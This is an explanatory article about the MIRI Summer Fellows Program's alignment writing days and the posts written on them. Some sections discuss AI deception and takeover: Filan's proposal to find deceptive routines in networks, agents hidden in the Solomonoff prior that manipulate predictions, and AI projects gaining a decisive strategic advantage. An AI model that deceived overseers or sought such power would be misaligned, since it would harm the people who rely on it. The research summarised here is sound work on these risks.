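# The AI Alignment Writing Days at the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, 2018 and 2019

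## The summer program, the new forum and how a writing day worked

On the AI Alignment Writing Days, 10 July 2018 and 22 August 2019, everyone at a residential summer program in California had the whole day free to write blog posts about AI alignment and publish them immediately. The organisers' post *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open* defines AI alignment as the problem of creating AI systems that reliably do what their users want, even when the systems have become much more capable than the users. Participants published on LessWrong, a public discussion site on reasoning and AI, and on the linked Alignment Forum, a site for technical research that the LessWrong team opened for testing on the day of the first event. The first event produced 28 posts. The second produced 34, according to Ben Pace, a LessWrong administrator who announced that event and compiled the posts from both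 years.

### The program and its fellows

Two Californian non-profits ran the program. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, worked mainly on the theory of alignment at the time. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, a survey written partly for donors, ranked MIRI as the largest group concerned only with AI as a threat to humanity's survival. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) taught reasoning skills in workshops.

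The MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP) began in July 2015, when CFAR ran three weeks of teaching for MIRI. In comments under their advertisement, the organisers said that the program was a last-minute idea and would go ahead only if they found at least 14 good participants. They also thought that nobody could have planned it a year earlier, because worry about AI had only just become respectable enough to interest many strong mathematicians and to fit with CFAR's appeal to a wide public. By 2019 MIRI was advertising the "fifth annual" program.

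According to an update MIRI published in summer 2018, 50 people applied for 20 places in 2017 and more than 170 applied for 30 in 2018, so an applicant's chance of getting a place fell from 40% to less than 20%. MIRI listed the program among its efforts both to hire researchers and to enlarge the field. In 2019, its staff interviewed each finalist once or twice before deciding. Fellows received free food and lodging at CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco. In return, under the terms in CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019*, they had to stay on site throughout and have no big deadlines just afterwards. These conditions made it easier than in most other settings to ask a few dozen people for an uninterrupted day of writing.

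The 2018 program went by two names. The organisers advertised it as the AI Summer Fellows Program (AISFP), and MIRI's update that summer used the same name, but Pace (2019), in *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018*, calls it the MIRI Summer Fellows Program. MIRI counts five annual programs between 2015 and 2019, which is correct only if the 2018 program is included.

Not everybody there was a beginner. MIRI's six research interns attended in 2018, its researchers taught and worked alongside the fellows, and guests came from elsewhere, including Daniel Filan of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. CHAI (2018) reported that he discussed alignment problems with MIRI's researchers and with newcomers, and gave a short overview of his own group's work. The invitation to write covered all attendees, and the 2018 collection includes posts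 by Filan and by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, both of MIRI. Treating the 28 posts as a sample of novices' work would therefore overrate what novices can do in a day.

In 2018 the organisers advertised that the program would improve four things: CFAR's general reasoning skills, clear thinking about philosophically confusing subjects, forecasting of AI and of ways to make it safer, and the ability to do technical research. They did not mention publishing. The 2019 list kept much of this but described the research aim more broadly and added making one's own progress "available to others through talks, papers, and models". The success of the first writing day may have helped prompt this addition. The list still did not mention blog posts, though the writing day served the new aim more directly than anything else the organisers advertised.

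The 2018 advertisement offered technical crash courses in reflection, logical uncertainty and decision theory. These are central subjects of agent foundations, the field most of the writing-day posts belong to. Its researchers try to work out what an ideal reasoner and decision-maker is, so that people can understand advanced AI before anyone builds it. They ask, for instance, how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to prove (logical uncertainty), how it should choose when others can predict its choice (decision theory), and how far it can trust its own reasoning (reflection). MIRI gave its motive for such work in *Welcome new contributors*, the greeting page of an earlier research forum. MIRI argued that failures become more devastating as machine intelligence advances, so the study of goal systems that would still work at that stage has to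 start early.

### The Alignment Forum

That earlier site was the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. MIRI opened it around 2015 with *New forum for MIRI research*, and by then the forum already held several months of MIRI's own work. MIRI wanted a place for serious mathematical collaboration that outsiders could still find and join.

By 2018 the old forum was hard to maintain and hard for new researchers to find their way into. It focused on agent foundations, one of several approaches to alignment, and people who worked on the others had no common place to talk. Discussion had also split between the old forum and LessWrong. In *Meta IAFF vs LessWrong*, a frustrated reader asked for a way to see only the alignment posts on LessWrong or, failing that, for authors to keep posting links on the old forum.

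The two teams spent several months discussing a replacement built on LessWrong's software. On 10 July 2018 Raymond Arnold, one of the developers, announced the test version in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org beta* (Arnold, 2018). The forum he described was semi-private. Anyone could read it, but only members could post or comment, and a few administrators decided whom to invite. Every post also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could comment. If a LessWrong user made an especially good comment on a Forum post, an administrator could copy it to the Forum, and its author could then vote there, though not necessarily post.

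Votes produce karma, the score that LessWrong attaches to posts and users. The developers gave the Forum its own karma score so that it would reflect what technical researchers thought of a piece, rather than the wider readership. Forum readers were to see only that score, while LessWrong readers would see both. Some disliked this, including a LessWrong reader who complained in the comments that the new marks and separate votes made the site's ranks more explicit than ever, and asked the team at least to hide them. The same reader could see the appeal of LessWrong hosting several specialised forums. The tension comes from the design, because researchers wanted a quieter space and the developers built one that was still visible from LessWrong.

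The software was also unpolished, which was a nuisance for people writing mathematical posts. Users of the old forum could write an essay elsewhere, with formulas in LaTeX (the notation mathematicians use to type them), and paste it in with little trouble. One early user found that a formula copied in the new editor stayed linked to the original, so changing one silently changed the other. The developers answered such reports in the same thread and soon added a plain-text way to enter formulas.

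The official launch followed on 29 October 2018, according to the EA Forum's reference entry *AI Alignment Forum*. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Oliver Habryka, LessWrong's lead developer, explained that the site would entirely replace MIRI's forum and take over its contents. He also presented three new introductory sequences (ordered collections of posts), which the team planned to release at about one post a day.

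At launch the Forum had between 50 and 100 members, and its developers expected slow growth. They had asked people invited to the test version how much they would write, and the 34 who replied predicted a combined total of about one post a day. At that rate, the 28 posts from 10 July would have taken four weeks.

Attending the program could be enough to get summer fellows into the forum, which admitted few people. An administrator later listed the usual routes to membership: writing comments on LessWrong good enough for promotion, doing alignment work that the administrators already knew and respected, or attending an event whose attendees they thought should be members. The same administrator had gone through old applications in the run-up to an MSFP writing day and approved three or four people.

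### How the days ran

The 2017 program produced about two posts, according to a comment from the following summer. The organisers therefore did not foresee what would happen when they set aside a whole day for writing in 2018.

That day, a visitor talked with the participants about what they might blog about, what the new Forum was for, and what blogging could do for them and for others. The participants then wrote up ideas they had already been thinking about, on any subject they liked, and published the results the same day. The writing day coincided with the Forum's opening, apparently on purpose, since Arnold mentioned that the team had invited a few people to write posts for the occasion.

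A LessWrong reader, surprised by the number of new posts, asked under Arnold's announcement whether this was the normal volume. The visitor replied that it was a one-off, and that the point was for participants to feel able "to just sit down and turn an idea into a blogpost". Any published post could meet this modest goal, even if it was short, half-finished or mistaken. The organisers published everything together partly because they hoped participants would comment on one another's posts once they had finished their own, but this happened less than they had wanted.

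Pace's 28 posts come from 24 accounts, several of them pseudonymous and one named "anon1". The program had 30 places, plus staff and guests, so some people there must have published nothing, or nothing that was included in the collection. The output was still more than ten times that of 2017. MIRI, the organiser, wrote afterwards that the program had ended in a "flurry of new analyses", and judged it better than earlier years at getting into alignment problems and at starting collaborations, but offered no measure to support that judgement.

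The team kept the format for 2019 but warned readers in advance. In the *Announcement*, Pace told them to expect something like the previous year's 28 posts from mid-to-late afternoon, Pacific time, on a site that usually received five or six a day. The purpose now sounded more ambitious, as participants would practise the skills needed for "forum participation as a research strategy". On this view, posting and answering comments are part of how a researcher makes progress, so they are worth rehearsing. But a reply under the announcement, posted from the event, described the goal much as in 2018. Most participants were not used to writing on the internet, and the day would let them go through the whole process of writing, publishing and getting feedback, some of it face to face.

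The same reply explained why the organisers did not spread the posts out, although readers asked for this in both years. The LessWrong team did stagger other material, including the Forum's introductory sequences. But too little of the program remained for participants to write on several days. Both writing days fell on the fourteenth day of the program, and in 2019 only two days followed. The more important reason was that many participants were nervous about publishing at all. Holding a finished post back until after the event would be like "delaying for a week on sending an email you're worried about sending". The worry would have a week to grow, and the author would miss the practice of getting past it. Participants would also have published without the company of other people doing the same thing in the same building.

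The organisers knew that this argument suited a training exercise much better than a publication schedule. They accepted that readers could not keep up, and Pace promised later roundup posts that would bring a few of the day's pieces back for discussion.

MIRI and CFAR ran the program and supplied the people, while the LessWrong team supplied the websites and, in 2019, the public announcement. Pace did not put together the 2018 sequence until 13 August 2019, after that summer's fellows had arrived and nine days before their own writing day. Pace (2019) gathered the second set in *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* on 1 October.

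In *AI Alignment Writing Day Roundup #1*, Pace reported 34 posts in less than 24 hours in 2019, but his sequence for that year has 33 entries, including the announcement. The sequences also show how freely participants chose their subjects. All 28 posts from 2018 carry the Alignment Forum's mark, while six entries from 2019 appeared only on LessWrong, among them an analysis of a situation in the party game Secret Hitler. MIRI's *September 2019 Newsletter* (2019) called that summer's program "very successful" and highlighted six posts from the writing day, four of them by John Wentworth and Daniel Kokotajlo.

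## The posts of 10 July 2018

Most of the posts Pace collected are about decision theory, probability and the theory of agents. Linda Linsefors wrote about the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle over what probability a person should give the outcome of a coin flip after waking with her memory erased. Joar Skalse argued that two agents can have the same source code and still pursue different goals. A few posts are about machine learning, including Daniel Filan's on neural networks and one from the "anon1" account on misaligned parts inside classifiers. Posts by Garrabrant and Demski, neither of them a newcomer, received the two highest scores.

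Twenty-four of the 28 posts went up between about 1.15 and 8.05 pm, California time. Another followed just after midnight and three more came later, the last on 21 July, so the usual figure of 28 slightly overstates the day's output. The collection also omits "Non-resolve as Resolve", which Linsefors published that same afternoon.

### Undominated choices

The usual argument for reasoning in probabilities is the Dutch book argument, which says that people whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. In *Complete Class*, Abram Demski (2018) objected that this only shows a problem in an imaginary game against a bookmaker, and that believing something is not the same as being willing to bet on it. He preferred the complete class theorems, a family of results from statistics that start from the decision a person actually faces.

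Suppose someone must choose without knowing which of several states the world is in. One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Choosing a dominated option is hard to excuse, because the chooser could switch without doing worse in any state. The theorem is that, with finitely many states and actions, any undominated choice maximises expected payoff under some prior (an assignment of probabilities to the states). The chooser need not have started with any probabilities.

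Suppose there are two states that look equally possible and three options. A yields 4 in the first state and 0 in the second, written (4, 0). B yields (0, 4) and C yields (1, 1). Neither A nor B dominates C, since each does worse than C in one state. But a fair coin flip between A and B yields an average of 2 in each state, which beats C in both. C isn't the best option under any prior either. Someone who gives the first state probability p expects 4p from A, 4(1 − p) from B and 1 from C, and the larger of 4p and 4(1 − p) is always at least 2. A is best when p is above one half, and B is best when p is below it. At one half, A, B and every mixture of them tie.

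The proof is geometric and treats each option as a point, with one axis per state. Because people can choose between options at random, the points they can reach form a shape without dents. No point in that shape improves on an undominated point, so a straight line (or a flat surface, if there are more than two states) separates the shape from the points that would be improvements. The slope of that line gives the prior. In the example, the line through A and B gives each state a probability of one half.

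The argument depends on the coin, because without it nothing would dominate C, even though no prior would recommend C. Demski also assumed that the chooser can put numbers on payoffs and knows what each action would yield in each state. And flipping a coin with known odds already uses probability, which the argument was supposed to justify. He sketched a repair that makes the coin's outcome part of the state of the world, but admitted that the treatment was brief.

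In the comments, a reader called jessicata objected to Demski's original claim that the prior would always give every state some probability. The counterexample is a forecaster, scored for accuracy, who says a coin has no chance of landing heads. No other forecast does better if the coin lands tails, so nothing dominates this one, but only someone certain of tails would make it. Demski corrected the post, although his original claim holds when there are finitely many options, as he had assumed, and the counterexample needs a continuous range of forecasts. His correction introduced a smaller error by saying that a choice is undominated "if and only if" some prior supports it. Someone certain of the first of two states is indifferent between the payoffs (4, 0) and (4, 1), though (4, 1) dominates. The argument for probability needs only the other direction, that every undominated choice is supported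 by some prior, and this is still true.

jessicata's more serious objection was that the theorem shows how one can describe a choice, not how anybody made it. Two people may settle a dispute by a bargaining rule that has nothing to do with adding up their interests. If they reach an outcome that no alternative improves for both, an observer can afterwards find weights under which it maximises a weighted sum of their gains. They never used those weights, and an undominated chooser likewise need not have a prior. Demski basically agreed. The theorem also leaves the prior open: option A passes the test for someone who thinks the first state likely on no evidence whatever.

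The bargaining example was apt because Demski had extended the theorem to groups. If each state stands for a person, an outcome maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities when no alternative is better for everyone. Demski took this as a strong argument for utilitarianism, but jessicata pointed out that the argument does not make the weights equal.

A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* later listed the same result, along with the Dutch book theorems, among the real foundations of expected utility. The commenter ranked it above the better-known theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose consistency axioms do not explain where the probabilities come from.

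### Probabilities for things one controls

Demski's theorem compares options while the state of the world stays fixed. About two hours before Demski published it, Garrabrant had argued in *Bayesian Probability is for things that are Space-like Separated from You* that this condition often fails.

In physics, two events are space-like separated when they are too far apart for light to get from one to the other in the time between them. Garrabrant borrowed the term for a network of facts, drawn as points with arrows from each fact to whatever it affects. The agent is one of the points. A fact is in the agent's past if a path of arrows leads from it to the agent, in the agent's future if a path leads from the agent to it, and otherwise space-like separated from the agent. Clock time does not matter, so an event from last week that has had no effect on the agent is not in its past.

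Garrabrant argued that an agent already knows its past and at least partly controls its future, so probability properly applies only to facts that are space-like separated from it. The usual defence of probability is that an agent with badly formed probabilities could switch to others that predict better in every state. This comparison makes no sense if the state changes along with the probabilities.

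His example was the sentence "You assign probability less than 1/2 to this sentence". An agent that answers 0.4 makes the sentence true, and one that answers 0.6 makes it false. If the penalty is the square of the agent's error, both answers get a penalty of 0.36. The smallest penalty is 0.25, for an answer of exactly 1/2. That answer is no longer a belief in any ordinary sense, because the agent can work out that giving it makes the sentence false.

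Commenters gave less contrived examples. One was the statement "I will go to the beach this evening", whose truth depends on what the speaker decides. One reader recalled a prediction market game at CFAR's workshops, where the instructors told players that the best strategy was always to write down their true probability. But players could break the game by betting on whether the game's last bet would be under 50%.

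The harshest critic called the post wrong at every level. The critic wrote that the theorems behind Bayesian probability do not involve time, that detectives and historians clearly need probabilities about the past, and that nobody's beliefs affect the date when the Sun will engulf the Earth. The Sun example does not count against the post, because Garrabrant's "future" contains only what the agent affects. The objection about the past is stronger, and Garrabrant partly conceded it. If someone picks a coin's bias at random and flips the coin many times, an observer who has seen some of the flips still does not know the bias. The bias helped to produce those flips, so it lies in the observer's past, but the observer still needs to assign it a probability.

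The same critic thought that Bayesians could handle facts that depend on an agent's beliefs by including the agent in the model. That may work for the beach example, but for Garrabrant's sentence the larger model leads to the same contradiction.

In a comment on his own post, Demski said the problem was whether the complete class theorem can make sense at all when sentences may refer to the agent's own beliefs. The user cousin_it doubted that even space-like separated facts have settled probabilities, because in the Sleeping Beauty problem the right probability of heads seems to depend on what the agent wants.

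Garrabrant kept working on these themes. *Embedded Agency*, which he and Demski published that autumn, is about agents that are part of the world they reason about. His *Finite Factored Sets* (2021) again does without clocks, and uses the underlying factors that two variables depend on to define which comes earlier. The July post looks like an informal early step towards both, though it offers no replacement for probability where an agent is in control.

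### Reading a network as pseudocode

Filan's *Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* is about understanding neural networks and has little to do with ideal agents. Developers train these networks instead of writing them line by line, and the result is a mass of numbers that nobody can read. Filan wanted tools that would turn a trained network into something like pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, so that developers could see how it worked without running it. A step could be as broad as "sort" or "detect cats", as long as developers could expand it into more pseudocode. The lowest-level pieces would be small enough for a person to understand with pen and paper within an hour.

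The outline had to be faithful, meaning that if developers put all the pieces back together, they should get the original network or something so close that the difference did not matter. To be safe, Filan suggested deploying the reconstruction instead of the original. He also wanted the steps to mean something to a reader. Describing a network of 256 layers as one function for the first 128 followed by another for the rest would be accurate but would not meet this requirement. An outline that did might include edge detectors that help to find floppy ears and textures, which in turn support a judgement about the whole picture.

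Filan had several reasons to think this feasible. Engineers could remove many of a network's connections, or store its numbers less precisely, without much loss of performance, which suggested to him that networks have fairly separate parts that do not depend on tiny details. Researchers had begun to group neurons and visualise what each one responds to. He also expected actions to be easier to explain than perception. People struggle to say how they recognise a laptop, but someone who can already recognise the pieces in Tetris can describe how to play it.

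The benefit would be large because developers could look for a routine for deceiving humans before running the system. Testing a system for deception, by contrast, means running it in an enclosure that must keep it contained.

Wei Dai, a programmer and long-standing contributor to LessWrong, replied that he had once completely rewritten another programmer's compression code because he could not work out a bug in it. He thought a network as capable as a person, trained only for capability, would be even harder to understand than code written by a human. It would be, he wrote, "spaghetti code written by a superintelligence". Training it to be readable as well would take expensive human judgement and might hurt performance, just as his rewritten code had been clearer but slower.

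Filan answered that he hoped to find some simple quantity that makes networks easier to understand, so that developers could reward it during training without asking a human each time. His reply depends on such a quantity, which he had not identified. He was wary of Dai's fallback of building a system from separately trained modules, because small modules might not combine into anything general and large ones would be hard to interpret too.

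He still favoured mechanistic transparency in *An analytic perspective on AI alignment*, where he wanted developers to judge a system before deployment, without a trial run. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* distinguishes his proposal from two others. The first is to use only algorithms simple enough to follow, which limits what the systems can do. The second is to train a small readable model to imitate a large unreadable one.

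This type of research is now called mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes its aim much as Filan did, as a complete account of a network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. As of 2026, researchers can identify many of the concepts inside large language models and trace how the models compute some of their answers. Nobody has produced a readable account of a whole leading model, so Dai's doubt about scale has not been settled.

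In January 2023 Filan added a note that conversations with Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field, had probably influenced the post, and apologised for not having said so earlier.

### Manipulating a prior

Vlad Mikulik's *Clarifying Consequentialists in the Solomonoff Prior* restates a claim by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that had long confused Mikulik. A consequentialist here is any agent that chooses its actions for their results.

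The Solomonoff prior is an idealised rule for predicting sequences of symbols. It gives every program that prints a sequence a weight proportional to 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a sequence is the total weight of the programs that print it. To make a prediction, one keeps the programs that match the data so far and looks at what they print next. No computer can do this in full, but theorists use it as a model of perfect learning from data. The weight depends only on length, so a short program loses none of it even if it runs for longer than the age of the universe.

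Suppose that someone uses the prior to predict the feed from a camera. The program one would hope for, which Mikulik calls the intended generator, simulates our universe and reads off the picture at the camera's position. The laws of physics may be short, but describing that position takes many bits. Christiano's argument then goes as follows:

1. Another short program simulates a different universe with simple laws. Intelligent life eventually appears there, and the long wait costs nothing.
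2. The inhabitants realise that their universe has a short program. Anything they write in an easily described place will therefore carry weight in the predictions of people elsewhere who use the prior.
3. They search for users who are about to make important decisions, work out what data those users have seen, and write out the same data. Their program now fits the evidence as well as the intended generator does.
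4. When the decision comes, they write whatever will make the users act as they want.

If their program is about as short as the intended generator, they control a sizeable part of the prediction.

Mikulik thought the argument did not need aliens. It needs only some sequences for which a program containing a reasoner that decides to print the sequence is shorter than the program that would produce it naturally. Most of the sequence's probability then comes from the reasoner. This shows that the prior is distorted somewhere, but not how often, or whether the distortion affects any sequence people care about. Christiano's version, with aliens, is more ambitious because it makes the false continuation roughly as probable as the true one.

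One commenter thought the arithmetic could not work, because a program that deceives people about a particular camera would have to specify the camera, which takes as many bits as it takes the intended generator, and then use extra bits to specify an agent. Another replied that the program only has to produce agents, who find the important sequences for themselves, so it never has to specify the camera. If one sequence in a quadrillion is worth influencing, agents who ignore all the others save about 50 bits. The sceptic objected that if a sequence is so useful to predict, there should be some simple reason for that, and hence a short natural program. The other commenter answered that a camera a robot relies on is more important than any other spot on Earth but no easier to locate. The sceptic then saw the force of the argument.

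*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a later and fuller defence, gives rough numbers for the argument. It estimates that the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few simple rules, might take 16 bytes to describe, including a starting pattern and a place to read the output, and that a universe with agents in it would take 10 to 1,000 bytes. Describing a real, important decision based on the prior would take at least a million bytes, a large margin in the manipulators' favour. These figures are guesses, and the lowest depends on intelligent life growing from a pattern in an eight-by-eight square, which nobody has shown.

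The same piece answers several objections. Simulating other universes would use up resources the agents could spend on things they value, but influencing many universes at once might make up for this. Agents with opposite aims might cancel each other out, unless a single simple universe dominates each decision. The dispute continued in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, partly over a story told from the manipulators' side, in which a long-lived civilisation discovers that its physics fits an abstract computer with only 22 states.

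Mikulik's own, more practical doubt was that hardly anyone would use the true prior, so agents who knew this would have little reason to interfere with it. He also expected the problem to shrink, and perhaps vanish, if the prior penalised slow programs. Any predictor that people can run has to take speed into account, so the argument does not directly apply to it. The weaker worry that a search for short programs that predict well may find one containing an agent with its own aims still applies.

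### The rest of MIRI's selection

MIRI's newsletter picked out Demski's post and Evan Hubinger's *Dependent Type Theory and Zero-Shot Reasoning*, but not the posts by Garrabrant, Filan or Mikulik. Hubinger's post discusses a formal language in which a computer checks proofs much as it checks programs. He had learnt from Nate Soares, MIRI's director, to imagine such a checker while working on paper. He proposed using the same technique on problems that allow only one attempt, by building an accurate mental model of the test and trying many solutions against it.

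The user steven0461 posted *Agents That Learn From Human Behavior Can't Learn Human Values That Humans Haven't Learned Yet*, whose title states its thesis. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) addresses a related problem, that people care about more than their actions can show, and proposes that AI should infer some values from other values as well as from behaviour.

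The last of MIRI's choices was Dacyn's *Conceptual problems with utility functions*, together with its sequel of 21 July, *Conceptual problems with utility functions, second attempt at explaining*. Dacyn argued that a utility function cannot represent all of an agent's values, because people also use values such as fairness to decide what to do when a game has no single rational answer. One commenter replied that the difficulty comes from players having to predict each other, and that anyone who cares about fairness can add it to the utility function.

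## The posts of 22 August 2019

In *AI Alignment Writing Day Roundup #2*, Pace again gave the count as 34 posts, although his collection has only 33 entries. The collection omits John Wentworth's "Embedded Agency via Abstraction", which MIRI listed among the day's highlights. Adding it would bring the total to 34, including the announcement, but it is unclear whether Pace counted this way.

The posts covered a wider range of subjects than in 2018. Many were still about decision theory and agent foundations, but Pace's collection also has posts on metaethics, on extracting knowledge from neural networks, and on why people differ so much in intelligence. A few posts on strategy discuss how advanced AI might arrive and who would then hold power. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the two highest-scoring posts on both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, one about rivalry between AI systems and the other about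 rivalry between the projects that build them.

### Racing to commit

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The payoffs below are illustrative, with the first driver's listed first in each pair.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| First driver goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

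If the first driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the second can only choose between losing 1 and losing 10, and so swerves. The first driver gains 1 by giving up the ability to turn. The second driver could have used the same trick, so each wants to do it first.

While one driver checks what the other has done, the other may use the time to commit. Suppose a driver expects that pausing to look would lose the race, for a payoff of −1. Throwing the wheel out without looking yields 1 if the other driver still has a wheel and −10 if not, so it is the better bet as long as the chance that the other has no wheel is below 2 in 11, or about 18%. If both drivers reason like this, both throw out their wheels and crash.

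Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The Commitment Races problem* that advanced AI systems could fall into this trap. His concern was with consequentialists in a narrow sense, meaning agents that consider only expected results and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to credible threats, unless it is worried enough about its reputation, so an agent that commits early can control those that commit later. Committing early means committing before learning what the other agent has committed to, regardless of clock time. Learning about the other side is therefore a disadvantage, although an agent needs that knowledge to commit wisely.

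Kokotajlo's example was two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then resolve to punish bullies heavily. One counts as bullying any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Years later they meet, disagree about what is reasonable and go to war. People seldom ruin themselves like this, but Kokotajlo thought AI systems might, because they could make a commitment irrevocable by changing their own code.

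He first dated the problem to 2016 and then corrected this to 2009, but a reader quoted a passage from 1984 in which the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed people who always carry out their threats. Parfit's answer was to become someone who always ignores threats, and to let everyone know it. But Parfit also imagined an islander who forgets that his neighbour has done this and threatens to blow them both up over a coconut, and both die when the neighbour refuses.

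Commitments work only if the other side learns of them, so one commenter suggested that a driver in Chicken could wear a blindfold. Kokotajlo replied that Chicken is still a race when blindfolds are among the possible moves, since a driver who wrongly assumes the other can see may still crash.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, thought that only foolish agents would race. Suppose he and another player have $10 to divide, he considers $5 each fair, and the other player demands $6. He would accept with probability slightly below 5/6. The other player would then expect slightly less than $5 and gain nothing by demanding more, however early they committed to it. Kokotajlo accepted that rational agents would probably handle such cases well, but was not confident that the AI systems people build would. Wei Dai doubted that there was a good solution even in theory. He had thought about the problem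 on and off since 2009 and did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that he had only described properties a solution should have. Two players who both follow his rule but disagree about the fair split will also sometimes end up with nothing.

Later proposals try to limit the damage. One would require a delay before commitments become binding. Each side could then confirm or withdraw its commitment, depending on what the others had decided. The delay creates new races, which the rules then have to manage. Another proposal looks for safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every side at least as well off as it would otherwise have been. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, lists Kokotajlo's post among its research and published an agenda on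 safe Pareto improvements in April 2026. A LessWrong post from April 2025 has the more optimistic title "Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve" (ASI means artificial superintelligence).

### How large a lead is enough

Kokotajlo's second post, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019), is about the companies and governments that develop AI. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to take over the world, whether or not it tries. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had imagined a single project whose AI improves itself so fast that it gains such a lead on its own. Their critics expected a soft takeoff, which Kokotajlo defined as roughly like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Many projects would then advance together, and it seemed that none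 could get far enough ahead.

Kokotajlo replied with a historical analogy. For much of history, a 30-year lead in technology was probably not enough to conquer everyone else, but from the Industrial Revolution onwards it plausibly was. If the necessary lead shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, a soft takeoff reduces it to between three years and about four months. Leads of that size are fairly common today. He also thought a project could keep its lead by hoarding its discoveries, because spies in a soft takeoff would have a few years to steal from a single company, whereas during the Industrial Revolution they had decades to steal from a whole economy.

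Paul Christiano objected that a project that hoards its technology earns less than competitors who sell theirs to one another, and in such a fast-growing economy would soon be unable to afford the computers it needs. Kokotajlo pointed out that DeepMind had lost money for years with the backing of a rich parent company, and that a government could tax the whole economy to pay for a secret project. Wei Dai suggested that a company could sell access to its AI without revealing how it worked, as Google does with its search engine. Christiano accepted that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war, but not that a company would. Another reader noticed that Kokotajlo drew a conclusion about companies from a history of countries, and said the right comparison would be a single company that travelled 30 years back in time.

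None of them found the mistake that Kokotajlo admitted in January 2021 in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has three years' worth of discoveries that its competitors lack. If everyone starts working ten times faster, the competitors can catch up in less than four months. By Kokotajlo's argument, the project needs a three-year lead at the new speed, so it would need ten times as many secret discoveries.

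If every project relied only on its own discoveries, leads in time would hold steady. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. A leading project that gets 90% of its new ideas from public research is more like a car that gets 90% of its acceleration from a wind blowing equally on both, and its lead in time shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century.

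Kokotajlo recommended leaving the post out of LessWrong's review of the best writing of 2019, although a commenter thought its main claim survived. He still believed what he had written about how large a lead is required and how common such leads are. He also thought a company doing 30% of the relevant research when the takeoff began would probably gain a decisive advantage. So the correction weakens the case much less if a few companies do most of the research than if it is spread widely.

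Kokotajlo later worked at OpenAI and now directs the AI Futures Project. Lawfare discussed "AI 2040", a plan he co-wrote for delaying superintelligence, in which the United States and China make their AI research transparent to avoid a race. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, about one of his earlier scenarios, compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons and argues that the first country to get it has a strong incentive to use it before anyone else catches up.

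### A safe bridge that the agent refuses to cross

Demski's *Troll Bridge* returns to agent foundations. He credited the results to Sam Eisenstat and wrote the post because the problem had no good introduction.

An agent can cross a river by a bridge or by wading, which is unpleasant but safe. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses it for a dumb reason, which here means that the agent's logic is inconsistent, so it can prove contradictions. Crossing the bridge safely scores 10, getting blown up scores −10 and wading scores 0. The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which almost all mathematicians believe are consistent. If they are right, the troll won't blow up the bridge.

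The agent knows its own program and the troll's. It looks for proofs of what each action would pay, and it crosses only if it has proved that crossing pays at least as much as the stream. The trouble comes from Löb's theorem. In the wording of *Embedded Agency* (2019), anyone who can prove that a proof of some statement would imply its truth can also prove the statement. The argument runs as follows:

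1. Suppose the agent has proved that crossing pays −10, and that it crosses anyway.
2. Its program lets it cross only if it has also proved that crossing pays 10 or 0. Crossing cannot pay two different amounts, so together the proofs show that the agent does not cross.
3. But arithmetic can also check that the agent has found a proof in favour of crossing, and hence prove that it does cross. This is a contradiction, so arithmetic is inconsistent.
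4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing really does pay −10.
5. The agent can work through the first four steps itself. It can thus prove that if it has a proof that crossing pays −10, then crossing pays −10.
6. By Löb's theorem, it can now prove that crossing pays −10. It can also prove that the stream pays 0, so it wades.

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, noticed a possible gap in Demski's version, which used Löb's theorem inside a supposition, where it is not valid in general. The argument above avoids this problem by using the theorem only at the end.

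Demski objected to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode, not to its refusal to cross. A consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that insists on proof can never establish that the bridge is safe. But it should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, and instead it reasons as if stepping onto the bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent.

Demski showed that a similar argument also stops an agent that weighs probabilities, even though such an agent should be able to consider an inconsistency very unlikely and take the risk. The agent gives probability 1 to anything it can prove, so finding the proof removes its uncertainty, and it refuses to cross even if the explosion would lose it only a millionth of a point. An agent that learns from experience might cross safely many times, then find the proof and stop.

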